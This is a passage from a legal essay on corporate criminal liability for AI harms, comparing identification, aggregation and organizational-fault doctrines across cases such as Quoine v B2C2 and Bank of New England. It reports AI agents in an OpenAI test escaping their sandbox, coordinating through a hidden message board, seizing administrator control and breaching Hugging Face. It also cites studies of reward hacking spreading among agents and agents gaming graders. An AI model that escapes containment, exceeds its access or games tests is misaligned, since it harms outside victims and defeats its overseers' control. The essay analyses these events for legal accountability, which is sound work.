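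The reform widened the group of people whose offenses can make their company guilty, but one of them must still have committed the offense, and in AI cases that requirement matters more than the changes. Reed Smith explains that the offense "must be proved against the individual", with whatever intent, knowledge or recklessness it requires.

### The programmer's mind

A court in Singapore has adapted the theory to software that acts without human involvement. B2C2, a trading company, used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by another company, Quoine. On April 19, 2017, the program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine had changed some passwords a few days earlier and failed to update its trading software, which left the exchange short of orders. B2C2's program then fell back on a price of 10 Bitcoin per Ethereum. Maxime Boonen,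 the B2C2 director who wrote nearly all of the program, had set that price so that the program could keep running when it found no usable orders.

Quoine canceled the trades and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defenses was that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it, which can make a contract void. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal asked instead whether the programmer, Boonen, had written the program knowing that only a mistaken party would ever accept its offer, and meaning to exploit the mistake. The majority found that he had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

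The court could look to Boonen's knowledge because the program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Since it "will do just what it was programmed to do", in the judges' words, they could trace a trade back to the person who had decided how the program should respond. The case was a contract dispute, not a prosecution. Boonen was also a director, so the court did not have to decide whether a junior programmer's knowledge would have counted as the company's.

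Working backwards in this way fails for a trained model because nobody wrote the rules behind its answers. Engineers can often make a model deterministic in the court's first sense, by setting it to give the same answer every time it gets the same question, but still nobody will have written the rule that produces that answer. If the pharmacy chatbot tells a father the wrong dose of fever syrup, an investigator may find people who chose the training data and approved the launch, but none of them decided what the chatbot should tell a parent about the syrup.

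Part of the Singapore approach still works. The judges said courts should also consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned after it was written, up to the time of the contract. Someone who discovers the problem and leaves the program running to profit from it has the relevant knowledge. That reasoning does not depend on who wrote the rules, so it also applies to a manager who learns that a chatbot is misleading customers and keeps it online because sales are up. The court was also willing to ask whether programmers knew of the type of mistake rather than its exact details.

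### Giving a goal instead of an order

The identification rule works well when a senior person orders the wrongdoing. The Law Commission gives the example of a director who has a press officer issue a statement that only the director knows is false. The press officer is innocent, but the law treats the company as having made the statement and attributes the director's guilty mind to it. The result should presumably be the same if the director had an AI system issue the statement. A director who asks the system only for better sales, and leaves the method to it, is much harder to convict.

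Experiments suggest that people behave less honestly when they can delegate like this. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report them. Another group could only set a general goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, so they could cheat without having to tell it to misreport any roll. Between 12% and 16% of them stayed honest.

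The stakes were small, and the participants were not running companies. They may also have been more legally exposed than they felt. English courts can treat a result as intended if it was a virtually certain consequence of a person's actions, even if it was not the person's aim. Knowledge generally includes willful blindness, which means suspecting the truth and deliberately not confirming it. In the die game, the machine could raise the payout only by lying, so a participant who chose profit could hardly claim that the lies surprised him. A sales director has a better excuse, because sales can also rise honestly.

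The experiments therefore resemble the Law Commission's example, in which an AI system learned to lie to investors, more than an ordinary fraud. They also weaken the idea that only large companies benefit from identification. Tesco had three layers of supervisors between its board and the man who failed to check the shelf. The sole director of a tiny firm can now be similarly distant from a wrong by giving an AI agent a sales target and not reading its messages.

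### The four incidents

English law would not govern most of the four incidents, but its offenses provide a common standard for comparing them. The natural charge for the OpenAI breach is unauthorized access to a computer, which requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorized. No one at OpenAI is known to have intended to access Hugging Face's systems. The staff who had warnings saw agents reach the internet and break into OpenAI's own download service, but that does not show they knew the agents would attack another company. The person most exposed to the charge is perhaps whoever approved the return to testing on July 7, two days after responders found that agents had compromised the service. But even if that person foresaw some risk of another intrusion, that would not be enough for this offense.

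On the known facts, therefore, there is no guilty person whose rank could matter, and section 250 changes nothing. It would matter if, for example, messages emerged showing that a head of research knew agents were inside Hugging Face and told staff to let them finish. A prosecutor might then have a guilty person whom the older rule could have treated as too junior to make the company guilty.

In the Mythos 5 test, the possible offenses are attempted computer misuse, for the malicious code, and fraud, for the invented people who vouched for it. AISI's staff intended the agents to attack the simulated networks, not a stranger's software project. AISI had also considered and accepted the risk of internet access, which is the closest anyone came to recklessness before the harm in any of the four incidents. That is still not enough, because even the English offense of recklessly impairing a computer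 requires the accused to know that the act is unauthorized.

Anthropic had published warnings about its model's tendencies, so someone senior there very probably knew of them. But a person can know that a model sometimes goes too far without intending it to, or knowing that it is doing so now. The reform might not apply to AISI in any case, because section 250 covers companies, partnerships and similar bodies, and the institute is part of a government department.

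Cruise is different because people committed the wrong that led to the criminal charge. No human was driving the taxi, and as McNeill notes, courts have repeatedly held that only a natural person can commit an offense such as dangerous driving. But Cruise's employees prepared and submitted the false report, and senior leaders knew about the dragging. A prosecutor would still need to show that one person both knew the report left out the dragging and meant to mislead the investigators. Quinn Emanuel found no intent to deceive. Cruise later admitted that the omission was meant to influence the investigation, but the company's admission does not by itself establish who had that intention.

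The reform could decide the case if the guilty person were the head of government affairs. The older rule would probably have cleared the company, since someone in that job takes orders from the chief executive, but under section 250 the same person might well count as a senior manager. The American prosecutors did not face this difficulty, because US federal law can attribute an ordinary employee's crime to the company.

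For Air Canada, the closest offense is fraud by false representation. A person commits it by dishonestly making a statement that they know "is or might be untrue or misleading", intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The words "might be" could expose companies that run chatbots to prosecution, since anyone who launches one knows that some of its answers may be wrong. But a manager who knows this and reasonably expects most answers to be right is not obviously dishonest, and there is no evidence that anybody at the airline wanted customers to rely on a false refund policy.

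If the airline had left the answer online after its representative admitted the error, because the answer helped sell tickets, a prosecutor could at least have pointed to a person who knew. But someone who answers customers' complaints would almost certainly be too junior under either version of the test.

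## Aggregation: adding up what different people in the company knew

In US federal courts, even an ordinary employee's crime can make the company guilty, but one employee must normally have committed the whole crime. Aggregation removes that requirement by treating what several employees separately knew or did as if the company had known or done all of it.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's web team reads the chatbot's logs and knows that it recommends 20 milliliters of fever syrup for toddlers. A pharmacist at head office knows that 20 milliliters would harm a toddler, but has never seen the logs. Neither knows that the chatbot is giving dangerous advice. If a court adds the two facts together, the chain counts as knowing that the advice is dangerous.

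The argument for aggregation is that companies divide work among many people, so the facts about any one danger usually end up in several departments. A rule that requires one person to have known all the facts excuses the companies where information is most scattered, and gives a company with something to hide a reason to keep it scattered. Robert Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It’s Too Narrow*, argues that these are the central cases of corporate wrongdoing, because combining many people's work into something none of them could produce alone is "what any effective organization is designed to do". He cites evidence that people blame an organization most strongly when they cannot trace the wrong to individuals inside it, and he expects machine learning to make such cases more common.

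### The bank and its good customer

The leading American case is about a bank's failure to report cash withdrawals. In the 1980s, US banks had to file a report whenever a customer took out more than $10,000 in cash. James McDonough was a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank didn't report any of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a felony if it was willful and part of a large enough pattern.

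The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the rule. The jury convicted only the bank, on 31 counts, and acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers.

The bank appealed, arguing that the instruction let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, disagreed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). It reasoned that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies "compartmentalize knowledge".

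On the evidence, though, the jury hardly needed to combine what different employees knew, because the head tellers knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the bank's duty to file reports. An auditor had discussed multiple transactions with them, and a May 1983 memo to every branch manager and head teller required them to report transactions that together passed $10,000 in a day. Another teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

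The judge let the jury add up what employees knew but not what they intended. The jury could find that the bank had acted willfully only if an employee had willfully failed to file or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. She told them to assess indifference by considering how the bank had informed its staff about the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings. The First Circuit found the evidence sufficient. Employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of dodging the reporting rule, yet staff had not asked whether they should report him.

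### Courts that refuse to add

A later American case tested aggregation without that extra requirement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired SAIC, a technology contractor, to advise it on recycling radioactive materials. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil fraud statute. The judge told the jury to treat the employees' knowledge "as if it was added together and combined into one collective pool". The jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims, and the total judgment came to about $6.5 million. The jury awarded $78 for breach of contract, which did not depend on knowledge.

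In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out the fraud verdict and ordered a new trial. The court said the instruction let a jury find that SAIC had acted knowingly even if no employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges called this "negligence or mistake by another name".

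The judges distinguished the bank's case partly because the intent there had come from particular employees. They also thought the False Claims Act already dealt with companies that keep information divided, because its definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A company whose structure kept it from learning the truth may therefore still be liable. The ruling interprets one civil statute, and the Boston court's decision still stands.

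English judges have rejected aggregation more firmly. In September 1997, a high-speed train passed two warning signals at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 151. Both systems designed to stop a train from passing a red signal were switched off, and the driver was alone in the cab. The train company pleaded guilty to a safety offense and was fined £1.5 million. It was not convicted of manslaughter because the trial judge held that the company could be guilty only if a person who could be identified with it was guilty.

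The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal of England and Wales to clarify the law. His lawyer suggested that a series of minor management failures could together amount to gross negligence. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the judges denied that "aggregation has any proper role to play" and left any change to Parliament. They relied on an earlier ruling about the Herald of Free Enterprise, in which Lord Justice Bingham said that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another.

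### Adding up careless conduct

The Southall argument was about carelessness, which is easier to add up than knowledge. Negligence is conduct that falls below a standard, and several modest lapses can together put a company far below it. Suppose three engineers independently check an AI agent's sandbox, and each normally misses a flaw one time in 100. All three will miss it one time in a million. If each becomes careless enough to miss it one time in 20, which is five times as often, all three will miss it one time in 8,000, which is 125 times as often.

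Australia's federal Criminal Code lets courts combine the conduct of any number of employees when an offense requires negligence. Under section 12.4, a company can be negligent even if no individual was, as long as its conduct was negligent "when viewed as a whole". The company must have fallen far short of reasonable care in the face of a high risk, according to the Attorney-General's Department's official guide, *12.4 Negligence*.

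The Code has a different rule for intention, knowledge and recklessness. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a company has the mental state required for an offense if it authorized or permitted that offense, even tacitly, but some particular person must have realized what they were doing and what the risks were. Australian prosecutors can therefore add up careless acts under section 12.4, but not separate pieces of knowledge. The distinction makes sense because three poor checks together make a sandbox less safe, whereas two people can each know half of something without anyone being aware of the whole.

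### What three reviewers believe

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give perhaps the best reason to think a company can have beliefs of its own. Suppose three reviewers at an AI company must decide whether a test is too dangerous to run. They agree that the test is too dangerous if the model can reach the internet and would misuse that access.

| | The model can reach the internet | It would misuse that access | Both are true |
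|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each claim wins a majority, but only Reviewer A believes both. The majority's views are inconsistent, although each reviewer's are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no group can guarantee a complete and consistent set of conclusions if it treats its members equally and settles every claim by the same rule, looking only at the members' views on that claim.

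The company's belief depends on its voting procedure. If it votes on each claim and draws its conclusion from the results, it believes the test is too dangerous, even though two of its three reviewers disagree. If it votes only on the conclusion, it believes the test can go ahead. Two companies whose employees think exactly alike can therefore hold opposite beliefs, so it is reasonable to treat a company's belief as separate from its employees' beliefs.

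This gives aggregation only limited support. If there were no Reviewer A, and B and C each knew one of the two facts but worked in different buildings and had never discussed them, the company would still know both facts under the instruction in the bank's case. Yet it would have no procedure and would have reached no conclusion. The philosophical argument supports attributing a belief to a company that formed one, so it does not justify attributing knowledge to a company that may have formed no view, as the instruction does.

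The legal scholar Constantine Nana tries to bring the two closer together. In *Corporate criminal liability in the United Kingdom*, Nana (2009) compares five rules of attribution and calls aggregation "the least inappropriate", but he would modify it so that courts look at how the company dealt with conflicts like the reviewers' when it made its decision. In a conference paper, *Do Criminogenic Employment Practices Truly Reflect A Company's Liability for Non-Compliance?*, he objects to the "random aggregation" of employees' acts in American courts. His version would be fairer, though it moves the inquiry from what employees knew to how the company made decisions.

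### The four incidents

Aggregation is most useful in the OpenAI case because, before testing resumed on July 7, different people there knew different parts of what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team | An agent was using a message board and had internet access it should not have had |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents in the cyber test were exchanging messages through the download service and using it to reach other parts of the network |
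| July 5 | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the service |

Added together, these pieces mean OpenAI knew that its agents were communicating with one another, getting onto the internet and breaking into its own systems. No single person is known to have held all three. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when the tests restarted.

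Adding up what everyone on this list knew does not amount to knowledge of the attack, because none of them knew that agents would break into another company. OpenAI describes the flaw that let the agents out again on July 8 as separate and previously unknown. OpenAI's records did show an agent using a stranger's Hugging Face credential in May, but nobody is known to have noticed at the time. Whether information held only by a machine can count as a company's knowledge is a different question.

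Recklessness is a closer question, because the combined knowledge arguably includes awareness of the risk. But Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. If a court counts the May team's observations as the company's, it should presumably also count the belief that the danger had passed. Someone who knew about an earlier escape but reasonably thought the way out was closed would not be reckless.

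A prosecutor would answer that no fully informed person could have reasonably believed this. The agents had repeatedly found ways out and shared what they learned. Rebuilding the download service cleared the message board, but the agents that rebuilt the board on July 8 ran on a model trained while the old board was in use. Anyone who knew all this should have expected the agents to try again. This argument is strong, but it relies on an imaginary employee who had all the facts. Unless a real person also expected the agents to try again, it shows only negligence.

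The evidence of negligence is much stronger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A rule like section 12.4 would let a court combine these lapses, but only if negligence is enough for the offense, and in English law it is not enough for unauthorized access to a computer.

In the Mythos 5 test, Anthropic knew that its model could do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI knew that the agents had internet access, that no one had told them to leave outsiders alone and that nobody was watching live. Together, these facts made the risk obvious. But aggregation only combines knowledge within a single organization, and a developer and a deployer are separate legal persons. AISI could have read Anthropic's published warnings, and if its staff did, AISI knew most of these facts without aggregation.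 Where a developer keeps such warnings private, splitting the work between two companies prevents aggregation.

Aggregation adds little to the Cruise case because so many employees knew about the dragging that there is no need to combine what different people knew. It is still unclear who intended to mislead investigators. The D.C. Circuit has said it is "dubious" of inferring such an intention from the gap between what a company's employees knew and what the company told the public.

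Aggregation could turn Air Canada's simple mistake into fraud. The staff who wrote the refund policy knew the true rule. If another employee had read the chatbot's answer to Moffatt without knowing the rule, the airline would, under aggregation, have "known" the answer was false. As far as anyone knows, no employee had read the answer, so the airline would lack that knowledge even under aggregation.

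### Groups of AI agents

Companies increasingly divide work among AI agents as well as people, and facts can be scattered among agents too. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson, describes a hacking group that split an attack among several agents to get around safeguards. The hackers knew the whole plan and are easy to blame. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work with no such person in charge. Some looked for security flaws, others for credentials, and others coordinated.

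Experiments show that a group of agents can also behave quite differently from its members. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

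Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code teammates had submitted and whether an automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

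Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each to cheat. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and none of the work was labeled "accepted". Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them.

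These were all programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The result also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. But cheating has also spread in a less artificial setting. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind project in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the other 34 had been marked as solved.

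This is awkward for a theory that adds up individuals, because a developer could test each agent alone, record a cheating rate of 7% and still be unable to predict what the team would do. Adding up the test results would not help, because the difference came from what agents could see of one another's work. Vaid's findings came out in November 2026, so they cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July. But a developer who now tests agents only one at a time, and then lets them share their work, will find it harder to say that the result was unforeseeable.

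### Can innocent minds add up to a guilty one?

The main objection to aggregation is that guilt belongs to a mind, and combining what two innocent people knew does not make either of them guilty. The web team that knew the chatbot's dose and the pharmacist who knew the safe dose had both done their jobs. Neither ignored a danger, because neither knew enough to see one. If the chain is guilty of knowingly endangering children, it is hard to say who knew they were in danger.

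Defenders of aggregation usually reply that the company should have put together what its employees knew. A pharmacy chain that lets a chatbot advise on doses ought to have a pharmacist read its answers. That seems right, but the chain's fault is then that it had no such check. Suppose the chain did have a pharmacist review the logs every Friday, and the father asked his question on a Tuesday. The combined knowledge of the web team and the head-office pharmacist would be the same as before, but the chain would be much less to blame.

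The legal tests for whether a company is at fault follow the same logic. The jury in the bank's case had to consider how the bank trained and checked its staff. The D.C. Circuit would accept a company structure that kept the company from learning the truth as evidence of recklessness. Under Australia's section 12.4, negligence may be shown by a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information" to the right people. All three depend on organizational fault, the theory that a company can be at fault through its own systems, policies or culture.

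Aggregation would not need that support if its purpose were deterrence. A company that answers for everything its employees know has a strong reason to get them to share it, whether or not the company deserves blame. But it also has a reason to let them know less. OpenAI's on-call staff learned about the message board in June because a monitoring tool raised an alert, and a developer with no such tool would have had less knowledge to add up. AISI, which did not monitor its test live, knew nothing about the attacks until the last morning. A court that only added up knowledge would treat the organization that watched more closely as guiltier. To avoid that, it would also have to ask how closely each organization should have been watching.

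## Organizational fault: the company's own systems and culture as the wrong

When a court decides how closely a company should have watched its AI agents, it is already judging how the company works. Supporters of organizational fault think courts should do this openly instead of looking for an employee whose knowledge they can attribute to the company. In their view, a company is at fault if its policies, incentives or routines were bad enough, regardless of who was on duty.

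The argument starts from the fact that a company's ways of working outlast its staff. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests each new chatbot for speed and sales, pays its digital team a bonus for launching on time and asks no pharmacist to check the answers. Within three years the whole team has left, but their replacements run the same tests, earn the same bonus and launch another chatbot that gets doses wrong. Punishing one of them would do little to protect the next child, because the chain would hire someone else to do the same job in the same way. Some companies have planned for such punishments. Drug company executives told the criminologist John Braithwaite, for his 1984 book, about the "vice-president responsible for going to jail".

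The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster shows the harm a bad routine can do. Mr Justice Sheen's official inquiry found that the ferry company's captains assumed the bow doors were shut unless someone told them otherwise, so a crewman who overslept could cause the ship to sink. Captains had asked for indicator lights, but managers ashore dismissed the request. Sheen described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The company's manslaughter trial still collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove the offense against anyone senior enough to convict the company.

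### From decision structures to the response after the harm

The philosopher Peter French laid the theory's foundation in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's own. In his example, Gulf Oil executives vote to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons, but if the vote follows the company's procedures and fits its policy, Gulf Oil too joins the cartel intentionally, for corporate reasons.

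French's account works best when a company does wrong by following its own written rules. Many companies do wrong through unwritten habits, and on a strict reading of French, if an employee breaks a written rule that everyone ignores, the act is the employee's alone.

Braithwaite and the lawyer Brent Fisse looked at how a company responds after the harm. Fisse proposed the idea of reactive fault in 1983, and the two developed it in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993). A company is at fault in this sense if its people do what an offense prohibits and it then unreasonably fails to correct the cause. They wanted courts to order such a company to investigate itself, discipline those responsible and change its procedures, with heavy penalties if it did not. This makes the mental state much easier to prove. It may be impossible to show what a company intended before an accident, but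 a company that reads a court order to fix its chatbot and doesn't fix it has plainly chosen not to.

Reactive fault, which judges a company by how it responds to an event, could let the company escape liability for its first disaster. It was never meant to replace all other liability, though, and much depends on which event counts as the first. If a near miss counts, the company may have had several chances to respond before anyone outside it was hurt.

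### Four legal forms

Australia's federal Criminal Code treats a company's culture as a basis for fault most directly. Under section 12.3, prosecutors can prove that a company authorized or permitted an offense by pointing to its culture, defined as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the whole company or in the part where the offense happened. They must show either that the culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offense, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. One relevant factor is whether the employee who committed the offense reasonably expected a senior manager to approve it. Prosecutors must also identify a human being whose acts can be attributed to the company, because the Code attributes the acts of employees, agents and officers, and an AI agent is none of these. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture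 provisions, so nobody knows much about how a jury would apply them.

In the United Kingdom, Parliament responded to the ferry and rail disasters with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organization is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of the organization. The way senior management organized the activity must be a substantial element of the breach, but prosecutors need not prove that any one manager committed a crime. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organization encouraged the failure.

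The first conviction, in 2011, was of Cotswold Geotechnical, a firm with about eight employees, after a trial pit collapsed on a young geologist. Most of the companies convicted since have also been fairly small, so the senior management requirement may have preserved some of the advantage that large companies had under the old law. Unlike the other criminal offenses discussed here, the Act could apply to a death caused by AI even if no human had committed an offense. For example, a company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis could be convicted over a death because running the fleet is an activity the company organizes. The Act applies only when someone dies, so it would not cover the fever syrup case if the girl only became ill.

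Failure-to-prevent offenses reverse part of the burden of proof. Since September 1, 2025, a large organization in the UK has been guilty of an offense if an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit it or its clients, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. "Large" means meeting at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The offense goes further than the senior-manager test because the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone senior knew about the fraud. But a person still has to commit it. In the Law Commission's example of the AI system that learned to give investors false information, no associated person lied, so there was no fraud for the company to prevent.

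The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant goes further than any of these statutes. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a company's intentions are found in its systems of conduct, and a court can infer them from how a system is designed and what it predictably does. If a gym lets people join in one click but leave only by registered letter, a court can conclude, without searching its executives' emails, that the gym intends to keep people paying. If a system works only when certain facts are true, Bant would treat the company as knowing those facts. A genuine design mistake is a defense until the company learns of the harm and keeps the system running.

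The High Court of Australia came close to this reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which taught vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. Recruiters working on commission signed people up, including some who had no real wish to study. The college had guarded against this by phoning new students separately and, before their debt fell due, withdrawing those who never engaged. In September 2015, with revenue falling, it dropped both checks. Enrollments rose, and many people ended up with debts for courses they never took. The court held that the college had acted unconscionably, and it could reach that finding largely by looking at which safeguards the college had removed and what it stood to gain.

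This case falls somewhat short of proving Bant's theory. It was civil, and unconscionable conduct does not require intention as fraud does. The acting chief executive, Blake Wills, also understood the risks, and the court held him liable too. The judges therefore did not have to find intention in a system that no person had understood.

| Legal form | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Must a human have done the prohibited act? | Protection for a careful company |
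|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate culture (Australia, section 12.3) | A culture that encouraged or tolerated the offense, or the lack of one requiring compliance | Yes | A genuine culture of compliance |
| Corporate manslaughter (UK, 2007) | Gross failure in how the organization ran its activities, with senior management substantially involved | No | Not guilty unless it fell far below the expected standard |
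| Failure to prevent fraud (UK, 2025) | Fraud by an associated person, meant to benefit the company or its clients | Yes | Reasonable procedures, which the company must prove |
| Systems intentionality (Bant's theory) | A system whose design and predictable effects reveal the intention | No | Genuine mistake, until the company learns of the harm |

### A training reward as a company policy

A company's systems can encourage conduct that its rules forbid. Wells Fargo, an American bank, prohibited its staff from opening accounts that customers had not asked for, but set sales targets so high that employees opened millions of them anyway. The targets were better evidence of the bank's real policy on new accounts than its code of conduct was. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people and in 2020 agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

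Training a model by reinforcement learning resembles running such a sales scheme. Engineers adopt a reward rule through the company's ordinary procedures. Computers then apply the rule to a huge number of attempts without anyone deciding each case, and it keeps affecting the model's behavior after the engineers have moved on. In one way, the company's system is more closely tied to the resulting conduct than it was at the bank, because a model's tendencies come from the data and rewards its developer chose, while a bank clerk already has a conscience and can refuse to open a false account.

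Some of the behavior OpenAI rewarded was company policy. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach as "highly persistent and diligent", and had trained it to be more persistent and better at collaborating with other agents. The attack consisted largely of many agents collaborating persistently on tasks that some of them could not complete. OpenAI did not want the agents to break into anything, but a company that deliberately strengthens a trait has good reason to ask what else that trait will lead to.

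The case is harder when training rewards something nobody meant to reward. Suppose the pharmacy chain trains its chatbot on customers' ratings. Parents prefer a confident answer with an exact number of milliliters, so the chatbot learns to name a dose even when it should send them to a pharmacist. The chain never adopted this as a policy, and French's theory gives no reason to call it one. It is better described as a flaw in how the chain operates, and whether anyone is at fault depends on whether reasonable testing would have found it.

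But if an engineer reports that the ratings reward guesses and her managers keep using them because satisfaction scores are rising, management has adopted that reward as company policy. Wells Fargo's case grew worse in the same way, because managers had received complaints about false accounts for years. By the same test, the rewards that OpenAI gave agents for exploiting flaws in their training tasks looked like a policy only if people there knew about them at the time. OpenAI pieced together much of that history afterwards.

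The comparison is also weak because a board can work out from its bonus scheme how a dishonest clerk would abuse it, whereas a developer may not be able to tell from its reward rule what behavior it will reward. The model may find a way to earn the reward that no one imagined. Its behavior can also change between training and use. OpenAI rewarded an agent for copying a program it should have recreated, which is very different from rewarding an attack on another company. Training records are therefore good evidence of what a developer encouraged but poor evidence of what it wanted. They can support a finding of negligence, or of recklessness if the developer knew about the reward and carried on, but seldom one of intention.

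The method of scoring a test raises the same issue on a smaller scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's account of the breach, reports that agents worked out within hours how to generate the answers to their tasks. They held the answers back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each one. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had built no such check, so the cheating would have worked. A school makes a similar choice, probably without thinking about it, when it forbids cheating but marks only the final answer.

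### The four incidents

OpenAI's breach fits organizational fault better than it fits identification or aggregation. The known facts include a shared login, a monitoring tool that raised an alarm, on-call staff who let the run continue and leaders who did not grasp what the staff had seen. Each person may have done roughly what the job required. The fault would lie in a procedure that let testing resume two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, without making sure leaders knew how the agents had been communicating. OpenAI says its network controls "balanced security and utility" based on how it understood the threat at the time. Most safety decisions involve such a balance, and a court would want to know whose job it was to update it as the warnings came in.

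None of the criminal forms would produce an easy conviction. Nobody died, no employee attacked Hugging Face and the agents were not associated persons. On Bant's theory, the sandbox OpenAI built suggests that it intended containment. A prosecutor would do better to argue from the restart on July 7 that OpenAI was willing to run a risk it had seen. OpenAI could respond that it rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw it knew about before the restart.

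Under reactive fault, the outcome would probably depend on the date from which the company's response is judged. Judged from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the company responded well. It stopped the test that day, shut down the whole family of models by July 23 except for one overlooked version, and published a long account within six weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. But on June 27, responders had found agents using the download service to move around OpenAI's network, and the first response was to let them continue. The earlier date seems right, because breaking out of a test is the failure a sandbox exists to prevent, even if the only victim so far is the company that built it.

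In the Mythos 5 test, a court could judge each organization on its own conduct, without combining what they knew. AISI chose to allow internet access, wrote no instruction to leave outsiders alone and had nobody watching. These were features of its standard testing, so they would have been present whichever researcher started the run. Anthropic's security program overlooked outside testers, and people in its review process sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks. AISI had more control over the danger during those four days in July, so its fault looks more direct. Both later changed their procedures. If the test had led to a death, the 2007 Act might have covered AISI, since Parliament applied it to many government departments.

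In the Cruise case, the theory applies differently to the driving and the reporting. The taxi tried to pull out of traffic because of a rule that Cruise had chosen, and no other incident comes closer to French's picture of a company acting on its policy. The fault, if there was one, was letting the car apply the rule when it couldn't reliably detect a person underneath. The false report is a much stronger example of bad culture. More than 100 people knew about the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel found an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. If an employee had made a false statement with the necessary awareness, a prosecutor could use that attitude under section 12.3 to show that Cruise had tolerated the omission. Cruise's response was late but substantial, and included a critical investigation and the departure of its chief executive and nine other executives.

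Air Canada should have had a simple routine for comparing its chatbot's answers with its published policies, particularly on refunds. The tribunal's finding of negligence amounts to the same criticism, so organizational fault adds only an explanation of where the carelessness was.

### California v. OpenAI

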